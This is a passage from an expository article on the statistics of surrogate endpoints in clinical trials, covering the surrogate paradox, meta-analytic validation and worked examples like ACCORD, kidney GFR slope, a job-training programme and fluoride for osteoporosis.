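Only the diagram with unrelated mechanisms leads directly to the paradox. In the others, the benefit is missing, exaggerated or overlooked, unless the treatment or S itself also does harm. Fleming and DeMets also drew the ideal case, in which S lies on the only pathway from the disease to T and the treatment affects T only through S.

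The paradox can occur even in the ideal case, since Chen and colleagues' antiarrhythmic example fits that diagram. An arrow from treatment to S shows that the treatment affects S, but not whether it improves S in some patients and worsens it in others. Someone who uses the diagrams as a checklist could therefore find no problem and still mistake the direction of the treatment's effect on the true outcome.

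### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Chen and colleagues proposed looking for "consistent" surrogates, for which the paradox can't occur. If the treatment improves a consistent surrogate S, and S improves T, then the treatment doesn't harm T. But their conditions for consistency concern the hidden confounders, so investigators can't test whether those conditions hold.

VanderWeele's more general conditions allow the treatment to affect T other than through S. Within every group of patients who share the same values of all confounders, measured or not, the treatment must not make good values of S less likely, a better S must not go with a worse T, and the treatment must not worsen T among patients with the same S. The example with the 60 and 40 per cent groups violates these conditions in both groups, because a better S does harm in the larger group and the treatment makes a good S less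 likely in the smaller one.

Another set of conditions uses only quantities that a randomised trial can estimate. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* states them for whole distributions, but the logic is easier to follow with averages. Let m₁(s) be the average of T among treated patients with surrogate value s, and m₀(s) the same average among control patients. The treatment can't lower the average of T if

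1. m₀(s) never falls as s rises,
2. for every value s, treated patients are at least as likely as control patients to have a surrogate value above s, and
3. m₁(s) is at least as large as m₀(s) for every s.

To see why, we can imagine changing the control group into the treated group in two steps. The first step gives the control patients the treated group's surrogate values but keeps m₀, the control group's relation between S and T. The first two conditions ensure that this doesn't lower the average of T. The second step replaces m₀ with m₁, which can't lower the average because of the last condition. The result is the average of T in the treated group.

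The three-level trial fails because 30 per cent of treated patients are at level 0, against 10 per cent of controls, even though treated patients have a higher average S. In the example where S improves but survival falls by 5 points, the third condition fails because, among patients with a good S, survival is 65 per cent with treatment and 77 per cent without it. A trial that recorded only S could reveal the first failure but not the second.

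*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) points out that such conditions help little in practice. Investigators can check them only in a trial that measured T, and that trial has already shown whether the treatment harms T. To apply the result to a new trial, they must assume that the relation between S and T is exactly the same there. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate that violates one of them may still correctly predict the direction of the treatment's effect on T.

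Yin and colleagues tried to avoid the need for data on T in treated patients. Their criteria use surrogate values from both groups of the new trial, outcomes of control patients from an earlier study, and an outside estimate of the average causal effect of S on T. For endpoints with two values, the argument is short. Let γ be the amount by which survival among treated patients would be higher if everyone's S were good than if everyone's were bad. If everyone's S were good, at least a share γ of treated patients would survive. In reality some treated patients still have a bad S, and in the worst case all of them are people who needed a good one. So survival with treatment is at least γ − P(S = 0 | Z = 1), and the treatment certainly improves survival if

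γ > P(T = 1 | Z = 0) + P(S = 0 | Z = 1).

The right-hand side is the survival rate in the control group plus the share of treated patients with a bad surrogate result. If most control patients survive, as they do in many trials, γ has to be very large. When the treatment affects survival only through S, the threshold for γ is somewhat lower.

Yin and colleagues applied this to ACCORD, a trial in which 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes received either intensive treatment, which aimed for a systolic blood pressure below 120, or standard treatment, which aimed for one below 140. S was no longer having high blood pressure after one year, and T was surviving for ten years. Outcomes under standard treatment came from an older British study. The survival rate under standard treatment was about 83.5 per cent, and about 9 per cent of intensively treated patients still had high blood pressure, so γ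 would have to be above 0.927. If treatment affected survival only through blood pressure, 0.688 would be enough. They estimated γ at 0.0135, based on the share of deaths worldwide that researchers attribute to high blood pressure, and concluded that trials of blood pressure drugs should also record deaths.

This is a reasonable recommendation, but the failed test is not evidence that the drugs kill people. Yin and colleagues designed the criteria so that whenever a surrogate fails them, some combination of hidden traits, possibly a biologically absurd one, would fit the same data and produce the paradox.

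In one of their artificial examples, the same available data are consistent with a treatment that improves survival and one that worsens it. The treatment lowers the chance of a good S from 70 to 50 per cent in half the patients and raises it from 50 to 90 per cent in the other half. A good S adds 20 percentage points to survival on average. If a good S lowers survival by 20 points in the first half and raises it by 60 in the second, the treatment raises overall survival by 14 points. If these two effects are swapped, the treatment lowers overall survival by 10 points. Yin and colleagues also prove that knowing only that S is beneficial on average, without knowing by how much, is never enough to rule out the paradox.

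### The paradox in individual patients

A treatment can have a positive average effect and still harm many patients. Ma and colleagues therefore defined an individual surrogate paradox. Suppose the treatment worsens the surrogate S in at most a share c₁ of patients, and a better S would worsen the true outcome T in at most a share c₂. The paradox occurs if the treatment worsens T in more than a share c₁ + c₂ of patients.

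The simplest case is when both shares are zero. Their example is warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes by making blood less likely to clot. Preventing strokes helps people live longer, but the drug also causes bleeding, which kills some patients.

In one of Ma and colleagues' constructed examples, the treatment does not worsen any patient's S, and a better S does not harm any patient. The treatment raises the rate of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, so there is no paradox on average, but it harms 23.5 per cent of patients and helps 26.5 per cent. The fourth criterion also holds, because in both the treatment and control groups, half of the patients with a bad S and three quarters of those with a good S have good outcomes.

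Of the definitions that Ma and colleagues examined, only a strong surrogate with two values always avoids the individual paradox. If the treatment affects T only through S, it can harm a patient only by worsening their S, or by improving it when a better S is harmful to them. These patients total at most c₁ + c₂.

With three levels the argument fails, because different steps can harm different people. Suppose 10 per cent of patients do worse at level 1 than at level 0, and another 10 per cent do worse at level 2 than at level 1. No more than 10 per cent do worse at the higher level in any single comparison. But a treatment that moves the first group from level 0 to level 1 and the second from level 1 to level 2 harms 20 per cent of patients.

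Few effective drugs would pass this test with both shares at zero, since most drugs harm someone. The individual paradox is therefore a poor reason to reject a treatment, but it shows that a good result on S gives no information about how many patients the treatment harms. Even a trial that measures T can only set limits on that number.

Ma and colleagues calculated such limits for the ACCORD Eye study, which compared intensive with standard control of blood sugar in 2,856 people with diabetes. S was a low level of glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, and T was whether damage to the retina had progressed. They concluded that between 3.3 and 10.5 per cent of patients had damage that progressed only because of intensive treatment. By their formulas, these limits imply that damage progressed in 10.5 per cent of the intensive group and 7.2 per cent of the standard group. The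 trial's investigators had reported nearly the reverse in 2010, with 7.3 per cent in the intensive group and 10.4 per cent in the standard group, so the analysis appears to have swapped the groups. With the published rates, the same simple limits run from zero to 7.3 per cent, so the trial doesn't show that intensive treatment harmed anyone's eyes.

### Estimating the risk

Since no realistic condition rules the paradox out, some statisticians try to estimate how likely it is. In 2015, Michael Elliott and colleagues proposed a method that uses several earlier trials that measured both endpoints. It assumes that treatment effects on S and T vary across trials according to a joint normal distribution. The effect on S in a new trial can then be used to predict the effect on T, with a margin of error. If the predicted effect is a gain of 2 points with a standard deviation of 2, the probability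 of harm is about 16 per cent. If a larger effect on S raises the prediction to 4 points with the same standard deviation, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. The method can also show how large an effect on S must be to make harm unlikely. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* extends it to account for patients' characteristics.

Hsiao and colleagues address the harder case of a single earlier trial. They estimate the curves m₀ and m₁ from that trial, then generate hundreds of random variations as possible curves for the new trial. Each pair of curves, combined with the new trial's surrogate values, gives a possible treatment effect on T. The "resilience probability" is the share of these effects that are negative, so a low value is reassuring, despite the name.

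One test of the method used two HIV trials that compared three-drug with two-drug treatment. The earlier trial provided 830 patients and the later one 352. The surrogate, S, was the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks. The outcome, T, was the change in the amount of virus in the blood, which is itself only a biomarker. The estimated probability of harm was 1.4 per cent, with a standard error of about the same size.

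That figure depends on how far the new curves may deviate from the old ones, which Hsiao and colleagues had to choose. With much larger and smoother deviations, the probability would have been above 10 per cent. A single earlier trial can't show which choice is right, because it contains no information about how the curves differ between trials. Hsiao and colleagues therefore also report the range of choices for which the probability stays below 10 per cent, and leave doctors to judge whether the real differences are likely to fall within it.

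With several earlier trials, investigators can estimate the variation instead of choosing it. Hsiao and Parast (2026) did this in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* and tested the method on simulated data. With ten earlier trials of 200 patients each, their estimates of the risk of the paradox averaged 76 per cent when the true risk was 77 per cent, and 8 per cent when it was 8 per cent. Elliott's method gave about 37 per cent in both cases, though Hsiao and Parast caution that their simulations did not meet its assumptions. Their own method was also inaccurate when they gave it the wrong shape of curve. Assuming straight lines produced an estimate of 84 per cent when the true risk was 8 per cent.

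One method for estimating the risk of the surrogate paradox was applied to data from schizophrenia trials comparing the drugs risperidone and haloperidol. The surrogate was improvement on an 18-item symptom scale, and the true outcome was improvement on a longer 30-item scale. There were too few separate trials, so each psychiatrist's patients were treated as a trial, and data from 26 psychiatrists were used to predict the results of two others. For one, risperidone had looked better on the short scale but worse on the long one, and the estimated risk of the paradox was 15 per cent. For the other, risperidone had looked better on both scales, and the estimate was 2 per cent.

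Hsiao and Parast take this as a sign that the method can distinguish the two situations. But the standard errors were 34.5 and 30.8 percentage points, far larger than the 13-point difference between the estimates. The psychiatrist's "paradox" may not have been real either. Hsiao and Parast required only six patients in each treatment group, and with so few people, two similar scales can easily disagree by chance.

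## Whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome across trials

To predict a new drug's effect on the true endpoint T from its effect on the surrogate S, investigators can look at how the two effects were related in earlier trials. Each trial counts as one observation, just as each patient does when a single trial is analyzed. Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes published an early version of this meta-analytic approach in 1997. In 2000, Marc Buyse and colleagues defined separate measures of association at the patient level and the trial level.

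Some trials rely on a surrogate without this kind of evidence. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* contrasts two protocols. One justified its surrogate, pulse wave velocity, by citing a correlation with heart disease and death, evidence that does not meet the checklist's standard. The other justified systolic blood pressure by citing a meta-analysis that compared, across trials, treatment effects on blood pressure with those on heart disease and death.

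### The two-stage model

Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, describe a calculation in two stages. Investigators first estimate the treatment effects in each trial. For patient j in trial i,

Sᵢⱼ = mᵢ + αᵢZᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ = nᵢ + βᵢZᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼ.

Here mᵢ and nᵢ are the control group's averages, and αᵢ and βᵢ are the treatment effects on S and T in that trial. The terms eᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ are the differences between the patient's results and the averages for patients on the same treatment.

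In the second stage, investigators plot each trial as a point, with its effect on S along the bottom and its effect on T up the side, and fit a line:

βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁αᵢ + remainder.

The slope λ₁ is how much the effect on T tends to grow with each extra unit of effect on S. The intercept λ₀ is the predicted effect on T of a treatment that doesn't change S, so it should be close to zero. Predicting from a single trial's relative effect amounts to assuming that λ₀ is exactly zero. Larger trials usually get more weight, and a fuller version of the model also uses the control group's average of S to predict the effect on T.

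Individual-level R² is the squared correlation between e and u, which measures how closely S and T are related among patients on the same treatment. Trial-level R² is the share of the between-trial variation in βᵢ that the fitted line accounts for. Both run from 0 to 1. R² has no sign, so a value of 0.9 could come from trials in which larger improvements in S went with greater harm to T. Investigators therefore also need to check the slope.

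### When the two levels disagree

Suppose four large trials each compare an eye drug with placebo. T is the number of letters patients can read on a chart after one year. One possible surrogate is the number they can read after six months, and another is a marker in the blood.

| Drug | Effect on letters at six months | Effect on blood marker | Effect on letters at one year (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
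| Weak | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow to act | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Wears off | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Individual-level R² | 0.90 | 0.01 | |
| Trial-level R² | 0 | 1 | |

Patients who read an eye chart well at six months usually still read it well at one year, so the individual-level R² between the two results is high. But a drug that adds two letters at six months may add either two or six at one year, and the same is true of a drug that adds six letters at six months. The drug's effect at six months therefore doesn't help to predict its effect at one year.

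Like the noisy blood test described earlier, the blood marker predicts any one patient's sight poorly, but each drug's effect on the marker is exactly half its effect on T. A doctor advising one patient would want the early eye test, while a company choosing between drugs would want the marker. Alonso and colleagues likewise argue that which level matters should depend on the purpose.

They also estimated trial-level and individual-level association in the macular degeneration trial, treating each of 37 centres as a small trial. For sight loss at six months as a surrogate for greater loss at one year, trial-level R² was 0.38, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 0.61. Their individual-level measure, which they adapted for yes-or-no outcomes, was 0.50. An earlier analysis by Helena Geys had found a wider gap, with 0.22 at the trial level and 0.64 at the individual level. These estimates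 are rough because some centres had only two patients.

A surrogate can even meet Prentice's fourth criterion in every trial and still be useless for prediction across trials. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper about testing changes to AI products, proves this with an imaginary set of trials. In each trial, the treatment raises S by either 1 or 2. Separately, a coin toss decides whether it raises or lowers T by 1. Within a trial, each patient's outcome is

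T = bS + random noise, where b = (effect on T) / (effect on S).

For example, if the treatment raises S by 2 and lowers T by 1, b is −0.5. The treatment enters the formula for T only through S, so the fourth criterion holds. The other criteria hold too, since S predicts T and the treatment affects both. Yet a treatment has a 50 per cent chance of harming patients whether it raises S by 1 or by 2.

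For the opposite case, Schultzberg gives the treatment the same effect, δ, on both endpoints and adds separate random noise to each:

S = δZ + noise, and T = δZ + other noise.

The effect on S now predicts the effect on T perfectly across trials. But S and T are unrelated among patients on the same treatment. Treated patients therefore still do better by δ than control patients with the same value of S, so the fourth criterion fails in every trial.

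The useless surrogate in this proof is rather artificial, because b has to change sign between trials, so that a high S predicts a good outcome for patients in some trials and a bad one in others. If b is the same everywhere and the fourth criterion holds in every trial, then βᵢ = bαᵢ and trial-level R² is 1. In medicine, a more likely reason for the two levels to give different results is that treatments differ in how they affect T other than through S, as the eye drugs do.

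### How sampling error distorts the relation

Investigators have only estimates of αᵢ and βᵢ, and chance moves each estimate away from the true effect. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, they blur the relation between the effects. The observed R² is approximately

(reliability of effects on S) × (reliability of effects on T) × (true R²).

Reliability is the share of the variation between trials that reflects real differences in the treatment effect. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on S have a variance of 4 and sampling error adds 1, so reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. For T, the true effects and the sampling error each have a variance of 0.09, so reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24, so someone who didn't allow for sampling error would dismiss a fairly good surrogate.

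Investigators can use the standard errors of the estimates to work out how much of the variation is noise and subtract it. Schultzberg simulated collections of 200 trials in which the true R² was 0.5 and half the variation in each estimated effect was noise. The uncorrected R² averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. But a typical corrected estimate was off by about 0.17, and most collections of medical trials have far fewer than 200.

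Sampling error can also make a surrogate look better than it is. In a clinical trial the same patients usually provide both S and T, so the errors in the two estimated effects are not independent. If chance puts healthier patients in the treated group, that group will tend to do better on both endpoints. Suppose the true effects on S and T are unrelated, sampling error accounts for half the variance in each estimate, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The estimated effects will then have a correlation of 0.4 across trials.

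Subtracting the noise from each variance doesn't correct for correlated errors. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, the true R² was 0.6, but the corrected estimate averaged 0.86 when the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and 0.98 when they had a correlation of 0.5. A model that fits both stages together can separate the association among patients from the association among trials, but it requires a lot of data.

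### The surrogate threshold effect

Even an accurate R² doesn't show how much a new drug must improve S before anyone can expect it to improve T. In 2006, Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on S for which the prediction interval for the effect on T excludes zero. With a 95 per cent interval and a line that investigators know exactly,

threshold = (1.96 × standard deviation of the remainder − λ₀) / λ₁.

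Suppose the effects on S in past trials averaged 4 points, with a standard deviation of 4. Each extra point of effect on S predicts an extra half point of effect on T, and the intercept λ₀ is zero. If the remainder, the part of the effect on T that the effect on S doesn't predict, has a standard deviation of 1, then R² is 0.8 and the threshold is 1.96 × 1/0.5, or about 3.9 points. About half of similar drugs would reach it. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 2, R² falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 7.8 points, which about one drug in six would reach.

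In practice the threshold is higher, because investigators estimate the line from a limited number of trials and the new trial measures its own effect on S with some error. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that a surrogate with an R² close to 1 can still be impractical if the past trials were too few or too small to locate the line precisely. They recommend a threshold well within the range of effects that earlier treatments achieved.

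A larger trial of the new drug reduces only part of the uncertainty in the predicted effect on T. Even with unlimited patients, the prediction would have a variance of at least (1 − R²) times the variance of the true effects on T. An effect on the surrogate just above the threshold is evidence only that the drug has some benefit, which may be small.

### Kidney function as a surrogate for kidney failure

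One of the strongest results for any surrogate comes from kidney disease. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Chronic kidney disease often takes ten years or more to cause kidney failure, but trials can measure the GFR slope, the average yearly change in GFR, within two or three years. The biological argument for using GFR slope as a surrogate is also unusually good, because nobody with chronic kidney disease reaches kidney failure without losing GFR.

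Inker, Collier and colleagues analysed 66 studies of 17 treatments, with individual data on 186,312 people, in *A meta-analysis of GFR slope as a surrogate endpoint for kidney failure* (2023). Patients reached the true endpoint, T, if they started long-term dialysis, received a transplant, had a GFR that stayed below 15, or had a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Over a median follow-up of about three years, 11,396 people (6.1 per cent) reached it. The treatment effect on T was a hazard ratio, roughly the rate of these events in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group.

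They compared two versions of the slope. The total slope covers the first three years after randomisation. The chronic slope starts at three months, so it leaves out any sudden change when patients begin treatment. The table lists effects on the GFR slope in ml/min per 1.73 m² of body surface per year.

| | Three-year total slope | Chronic slope |
|---|---|---|
| Trial-level R² (95% interval) | 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00) | 0.55 (0.25 to 0.77) |
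| Range of hazard ratios predicted from a benefit of 0.75 in a large new trial | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.51 to 1.18 |
| Surrogate threshold effect | 0.44 | 1.26 |

For the total slope, each additional benefit of 0.75 went with a 23 per cent lower hazard of the true endpoint. The intercept was close to zero, so a treatment that didn't change the slope would probably have little effect on kidney failure. Inker and colleagues also left out each study in turn and predicted its result from the others. Nine of the 66 results fell outside the 90 per cent prediction range, where about seven would be expected by chance.

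The chronic slope is a worse predictor because it can leave out early harm. Suppose a drug lowers GFR by 3 units in the first weeks and then slows the decline by 1 unit a year. The chronic slope shows a benefit, but after three years patients have roughly the same GFR as they would have had without the drug. The total slope includes both the early loss and the slower decline that follows.

In an earlier analysis of 47 treatment comparisons, the two versions looked equally good, with an R² of 0.97 for the total slope and 0.96 for the chronic slope. The 95 per cent interval for the chronic slope's R² ran from 0.63 to 1.00. When the researchers added newer drugs and more people with heart disease, that R² fell to 0.55, below the earlier interval. The interval had accounted only for chance within one collection of trials, not for new kinds of treatments and patients.

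The result for the total slope is strong partly because S and T overlap. A doubling of creatinine corresponds to a 57 per cent fall in GFR, so a drug that slows the loss of GFR will almost automatically delay that doubling. When Inker and colleagues removed the doubling of creatinine from T, but still counted a GFR below 15 as kidney failure, R² fell only to 0.92, though the interval widened to between 0.56 and 0.99. Neither version of T included deaths or heart attacks, so a drug that protected the kidneys but damaged the heart could do well on both S and T.

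A shorter trial also weakens the surrogate somewhat. Over two years, R² for the total slope was 0.87, and treatments with no effect on the slope still tended to reduce kidney failure slightly. Odler and Fu (2024), in *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression*, conclude that investigators should choose the version of the slope and the length of follow-up to suit the disease and the treatment.

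### Too few trials, or the wrong mixture

For many diseases, investigators have fewer than 66 studies to compare. Molenberghs and colleagues had five trials that compared risperidone with older drugs for schizophrenia. Their surrogate, S, was a 30-item symptom scale, and their true endpoint, T, was the doctor's overall rating of improvement. A line can fit five points well by chance. Even if the effects on S and T were unrelated, R² would average 0.25, or 0.5 if the regression also used the control group's average of S.

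To get more data points than the five trials provided, the researchers treated each of the 176 doctors in the trials as a separate unit. Trial-level R² was consistently lower than when they used the five trials as units. But some doctors had treated only two patients, so the estimates of their effects were very imprecise. When the researchers reduced both endpoints to yes-or-no results, R² was about 0.5, with intervals from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, which are too wide to show whether the surrogate is nearly useless or quite good.

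Combining different classes of treatment provides more trials, but it can create a relation that doesn't exist within any one class. Schultzberg gives an example with two classes, one where the effects on S and T both average −3 and one where they both average 3. Within each class, the effects have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated, so R² is zero. When the classes are combined, R² is 0.81.

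In medicine, this could happen if older drugs had small effects on both endpoints and newer drugs had large effects on both, for unrelated reasons. The combined line would correctly predict that the newer drugs are better on average. But it would not help a company or regulator choose between two of the newer drugs, which may be the decision they face.

Drug class is one example of confounding between trials. Patients are randomised within each trial, but the size of the effect on S isn't randomised across trials. Trials with higher doses or sicker patients may find larger effects on both S and T, even if changing S does nothing for patients. Each αᵢ and βᵢ is an average causal effect, which is why Joffe and Greene, as cited by Molenberghs and colleagues, consider the meta-analytic approach essentially causal. The relation between αᵢ and βᵢ is still only an association. Investigators could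 adjust for dose or severity, but with a dozen trials they can't adjust for many variables.

The available trials may also be a biased selection, because companies often test a drug's effect on T only if the drug has already done well on S. Schultzberg gives an example in which the true R² is 0.6, but the data include only treatments whose estimated effect on S was above average. This selection narrows the spread of effects so much that subtracting the sampling error removes more variation than the data contain, and the corrected R² is 1.

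### What counts as a strong association

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for the national health system, judges surrogates by fixed cut-offs, described in *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a paper on prostate cancer. A surrogate is highly reliable if the lower 95 per cent confidence limit for the trial-level correlation R is at least 0.85 (R² of 0.72). It is invalid if the upper limit is no more than 0.70 (R² of 0.49). Otherwise it is uncertain. By these rules, the three-year GFR slope is highly reliable and the chronic slope is uncertain.

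*End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* applies the cut-offs to the estimated correlation instead of its confidence limits. A correlation of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.95 would be strong by that method but uncertain under IQWiG's rules. The paper also uses the same cut-offs for individual patients, while acknowledging that nobody has formally established them for that purpose.

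A fixed cut-off for R² has a deeper problem, because R² depends on how much the past treatments varied in their effects on S. In the example with a threshold of 3.9 points, these effects had a standard deviation of 4 and R² was 0.8. If the standard deviation had been 2, with the same line and the same remainder, R² would have been 0.5. The prediction for a new drug would be just as accurate and the threshold would still be 3.9. The surrogate threshold effect is therefore a better guide for a particular decision, although its 95 per cent interval is also a convention.

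### Cancer surrogates

Many cancer trials measure tumour shrinkage or progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, instead of overall survival. According to *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy*, treatment effects on shrinkage often predict effects on progression-free survival well, at least for chemotherapy and targeted drugs. But across trials, effects on either surrogate usually have a weak or moderate association with effects on overall survival. Several researchers have examined these associations for immunotherapy drugs called checkpoint inhibitors, but none had individual patient data from all the trials.

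Decision-makers often don't receive even a weak estimate. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 cancer appraisals by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on which treatments the health service in England should fund. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates, in most cases because the trials had not yet followed patients long enough to measure overall survival. Only 11 had support from randomised trials. For six of the 37, the appraisal gave some measure of association with the final outcome, and the reported correlations between treatment effects ranged from 0.40 to 0.95. Only two had an estimate of how large an effect to expect on the final outcome.

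These figures don't show how many of the 37 surrogates were good, because most appraisals gave no measure of association. NICE also sets no minimum correlation, so a surrogate that IQWiG would reject might be acceptable in England.

The prostate cancer paper is more critical, describing surrogates as generally poor predictors of survival and quality of life. It cites a review in which only 14 per cent of cancer drugs approved on the basis of surrogates later showed an improvement in overall survival. The surrogate was not necessarily wrong for the other 86 per cent, because some of the later trials may have been too small to detect a real improvement or may not have measured survival.

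*Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* uses simulated trials of cancer screening to show how easily a trial can detect an effect on the surrogate but miss one on the outcome. On average, the trials had a 76 per cent chance of detecting an effect on the number of advanced cancers, but only a 37 per cent chance of detecting one on cancer deaths. One trial that finds an effect only on advanced cancers therefore can't prove that they are a poor surrogate for deaths. People often cite a large British trial of ovarian cancer screening as proof, because it found fewer stage IV cancers but no reduction in deaths.

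Even a strong association may apply only to a narrow group of patients. *Correlation between pathologic complete response, event-free survival/disease-free survival and overall survival* reports that researchers found progression-free survival to be a valid surrogate for overall survival in triple-negative breast cancer, a form that lacks the three usual drug targets. It warns that a surrogate's reliability depends on the type and stage of the tumour, the patient's previous treatments and how the new drug works.

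## Surrogates validated in one setting and used in another

A trial that measures only a surrogate (S) relies on earlier studies for the relation between S and the true endpoint (T). Those studies may have tested another drug, in other patients, when doctors treated the disease differently. Using a relation learned in one setting to draw conclusions in another is called transport. The relation may not hold for a new treatment, as Prentice warned, but it may also fail in new patients, over longer follow-up, or if the care patients receive later changes.

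### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) describes an investigator with two data sets. In a new trial, the investigator randomises people and records S, but can't wait long enough to observe T. An older data set contains S and T for other people, but doesn't record who received the treatment. Both data sets include background characteristics, X, such as age and education.

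The investigator uses the older data to predict T from S and X. This prediction is the surrogate index. The investigator then calculates the index for everyone in the new trial and compares its average between the treatment groups. S can consist of several early outcomes, which the index weights by how well they predict T.

Suppose a trial finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older school records, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect on finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points.

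Besides randomisation (or something equivalent), the method needs two assumptions. Surrogacy is Prentice's fourth criterion with background characteristics added, so that in the new trial

f(T | S, X, Z) = f(T | S, X).

Comparability means that people with the same S and X have the same distribution of T in both settings:

f(T | S, X, new setting) = f(T | S, X, old setting).

The older data must also include people with the same values of S and X as the trial participants. Athey and colleagues believe that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it.

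If S has two values and there are no background characteristics, the error from a failure of comparability is

error = (gap in T between S = 1 and S = 0 in the new setting − the same gap in the old setting) × effect on S.

For example, suppose a good surrogate result added 20 percentage points to survival in the older data but adds only 5 in the new patients. If the treatment raises the share of patients with good results by 30 points, an investigator using the older data will predict a 6-point gain in survival, when the real gain is 1.5 points.

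The formula also shows that some differences between settings are harmless. If the new patients are sicker and their survival is 10 points lower at every value of S, the gap in survival between good and bad results is unchanged. The comparability assumption is false, but the predicted treatment effect is still correct because the lower survival affects both treatment groups equally.

When surrogacy fails, the error equals the average effect the treatment still has among people with the same S and X. An unmeasured trait can break both assumptions. In the earlier example of robust and frail patients, an index built only from untreated patients would predict a 35-point gain in survival, when the real gain is 15 points.

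Researchers can't detect any of this from the two data sets. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications, because neither data set contains both Z and T. The possible size of the error has no limit if T can take any value, but it is limited if T is a yes-or-no outcome.

Using several surrogates can make the assumptions more believable. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online shop that uses clicks on an advertisement as a surrogate for purchases. In data from informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A misleading advertisement could attract many clicks from people uninterested in the product, and an index based on clicks alone would then predict too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the shop's website would probably reduce the error, because people tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

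### A job-training programme

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a trial whose long-run result they already knew. In the 1980s, California randomly assigned welfare recipients to a programme called Greater Avenues to Independence, which helped them find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people entered the programme and 1,040 served as controls. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

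Athey and colleagues set aside the long-run results from Riverside and tried to predict them. They built the index from 13,725 people at three other Californian sites, without using data on who had been in the programme there. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters.

| Quarters of early data used | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
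|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year effect. Assuming that the early effect would last would have led to a prediction of 11.7 points, almost double the actual effect. The index did better because the data from the other sites showed how quickly an early advantage in employment fades. The index also predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, close to the actual $249.

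Part of this success was guaranteed because T, average employment over all 36 quarters, included the six quarters that served as surrogates. Those six quarters account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. For the other 30, the prediction works out to about 5.0 points and the actual effect to 5.3, which is still impressive.

The prediction had a standard error of 0.5 points, less than half that of the direct estimate. The index excludes changes in employment that early results don't predict, and under surrogacy those changes are noise. If surrogacy is false, the smaller standard error only makes a wrong prediction look more certain.

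Athey and colleagues had the missing data, so they could also test the assumptions. Among people with similar records over the first six quarters, those in the programme later differed from controls by only 0.2 points, so surrogacy looked reasonable. Among people with similar records over just the first quarter, the difference was 5.0 points. Comparability failed its test, because average employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people with the same early records elsewhere, a gap of three standard errors.

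The index may have worked anyway because this gap was similar for everyone and so cancelled out between the treatment groups. This also makes the test a poor guide to the index's error, because it compares average levels of T, while the error depends on whether the relation between S and T differs between settings. Two sites could have the same average T and still need different indices.

The choice of six quarters is also a problem. Predictions from one to three quarters were far too low, and without the nine-year results nobody could have been sure that six would be enough. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a public library of early outcomes that have predicted long-run effects in several studies. Researchers would still need to be careful when using it for new kinds of programme. Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find. A two-year college course would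 keep people out of work at first, so an index learned from job-search programmes might predict harm even if the graduates later earned far more.

### Bone density and fluoride

Osteoporosis makes bones easy to break. Doctors diagnose it by using X-rays to measure bone density, the amount of mineral in a bone. People with lower density have more fractures, and in the 1980s this association was the main support for using density as a surrogate for fractures. Sodium fluoride stimulates the cells that form bone, and it raised density in the spine more than any other drug then in use. Lawrence Riggs and his colleagues at the Mayo Clinic had also found fewer spinal fractures in women taking fluoride, but they had not randomised the women.

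Riggs and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, published in 1990, in which 202 post-menopausal women with osteoporosis and previous spinal fractures took either fluoride or a placebo for four years. All the women also took calcium. Compared with placebo, fluoride increased median bone density by 35 per cent in the lower spine and by 12 per cent in the neck of the thigh bone, part of the hip. The women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures and those on placebo had 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fractures elsewhere were three times as common on fluoride, with 72 against 24.

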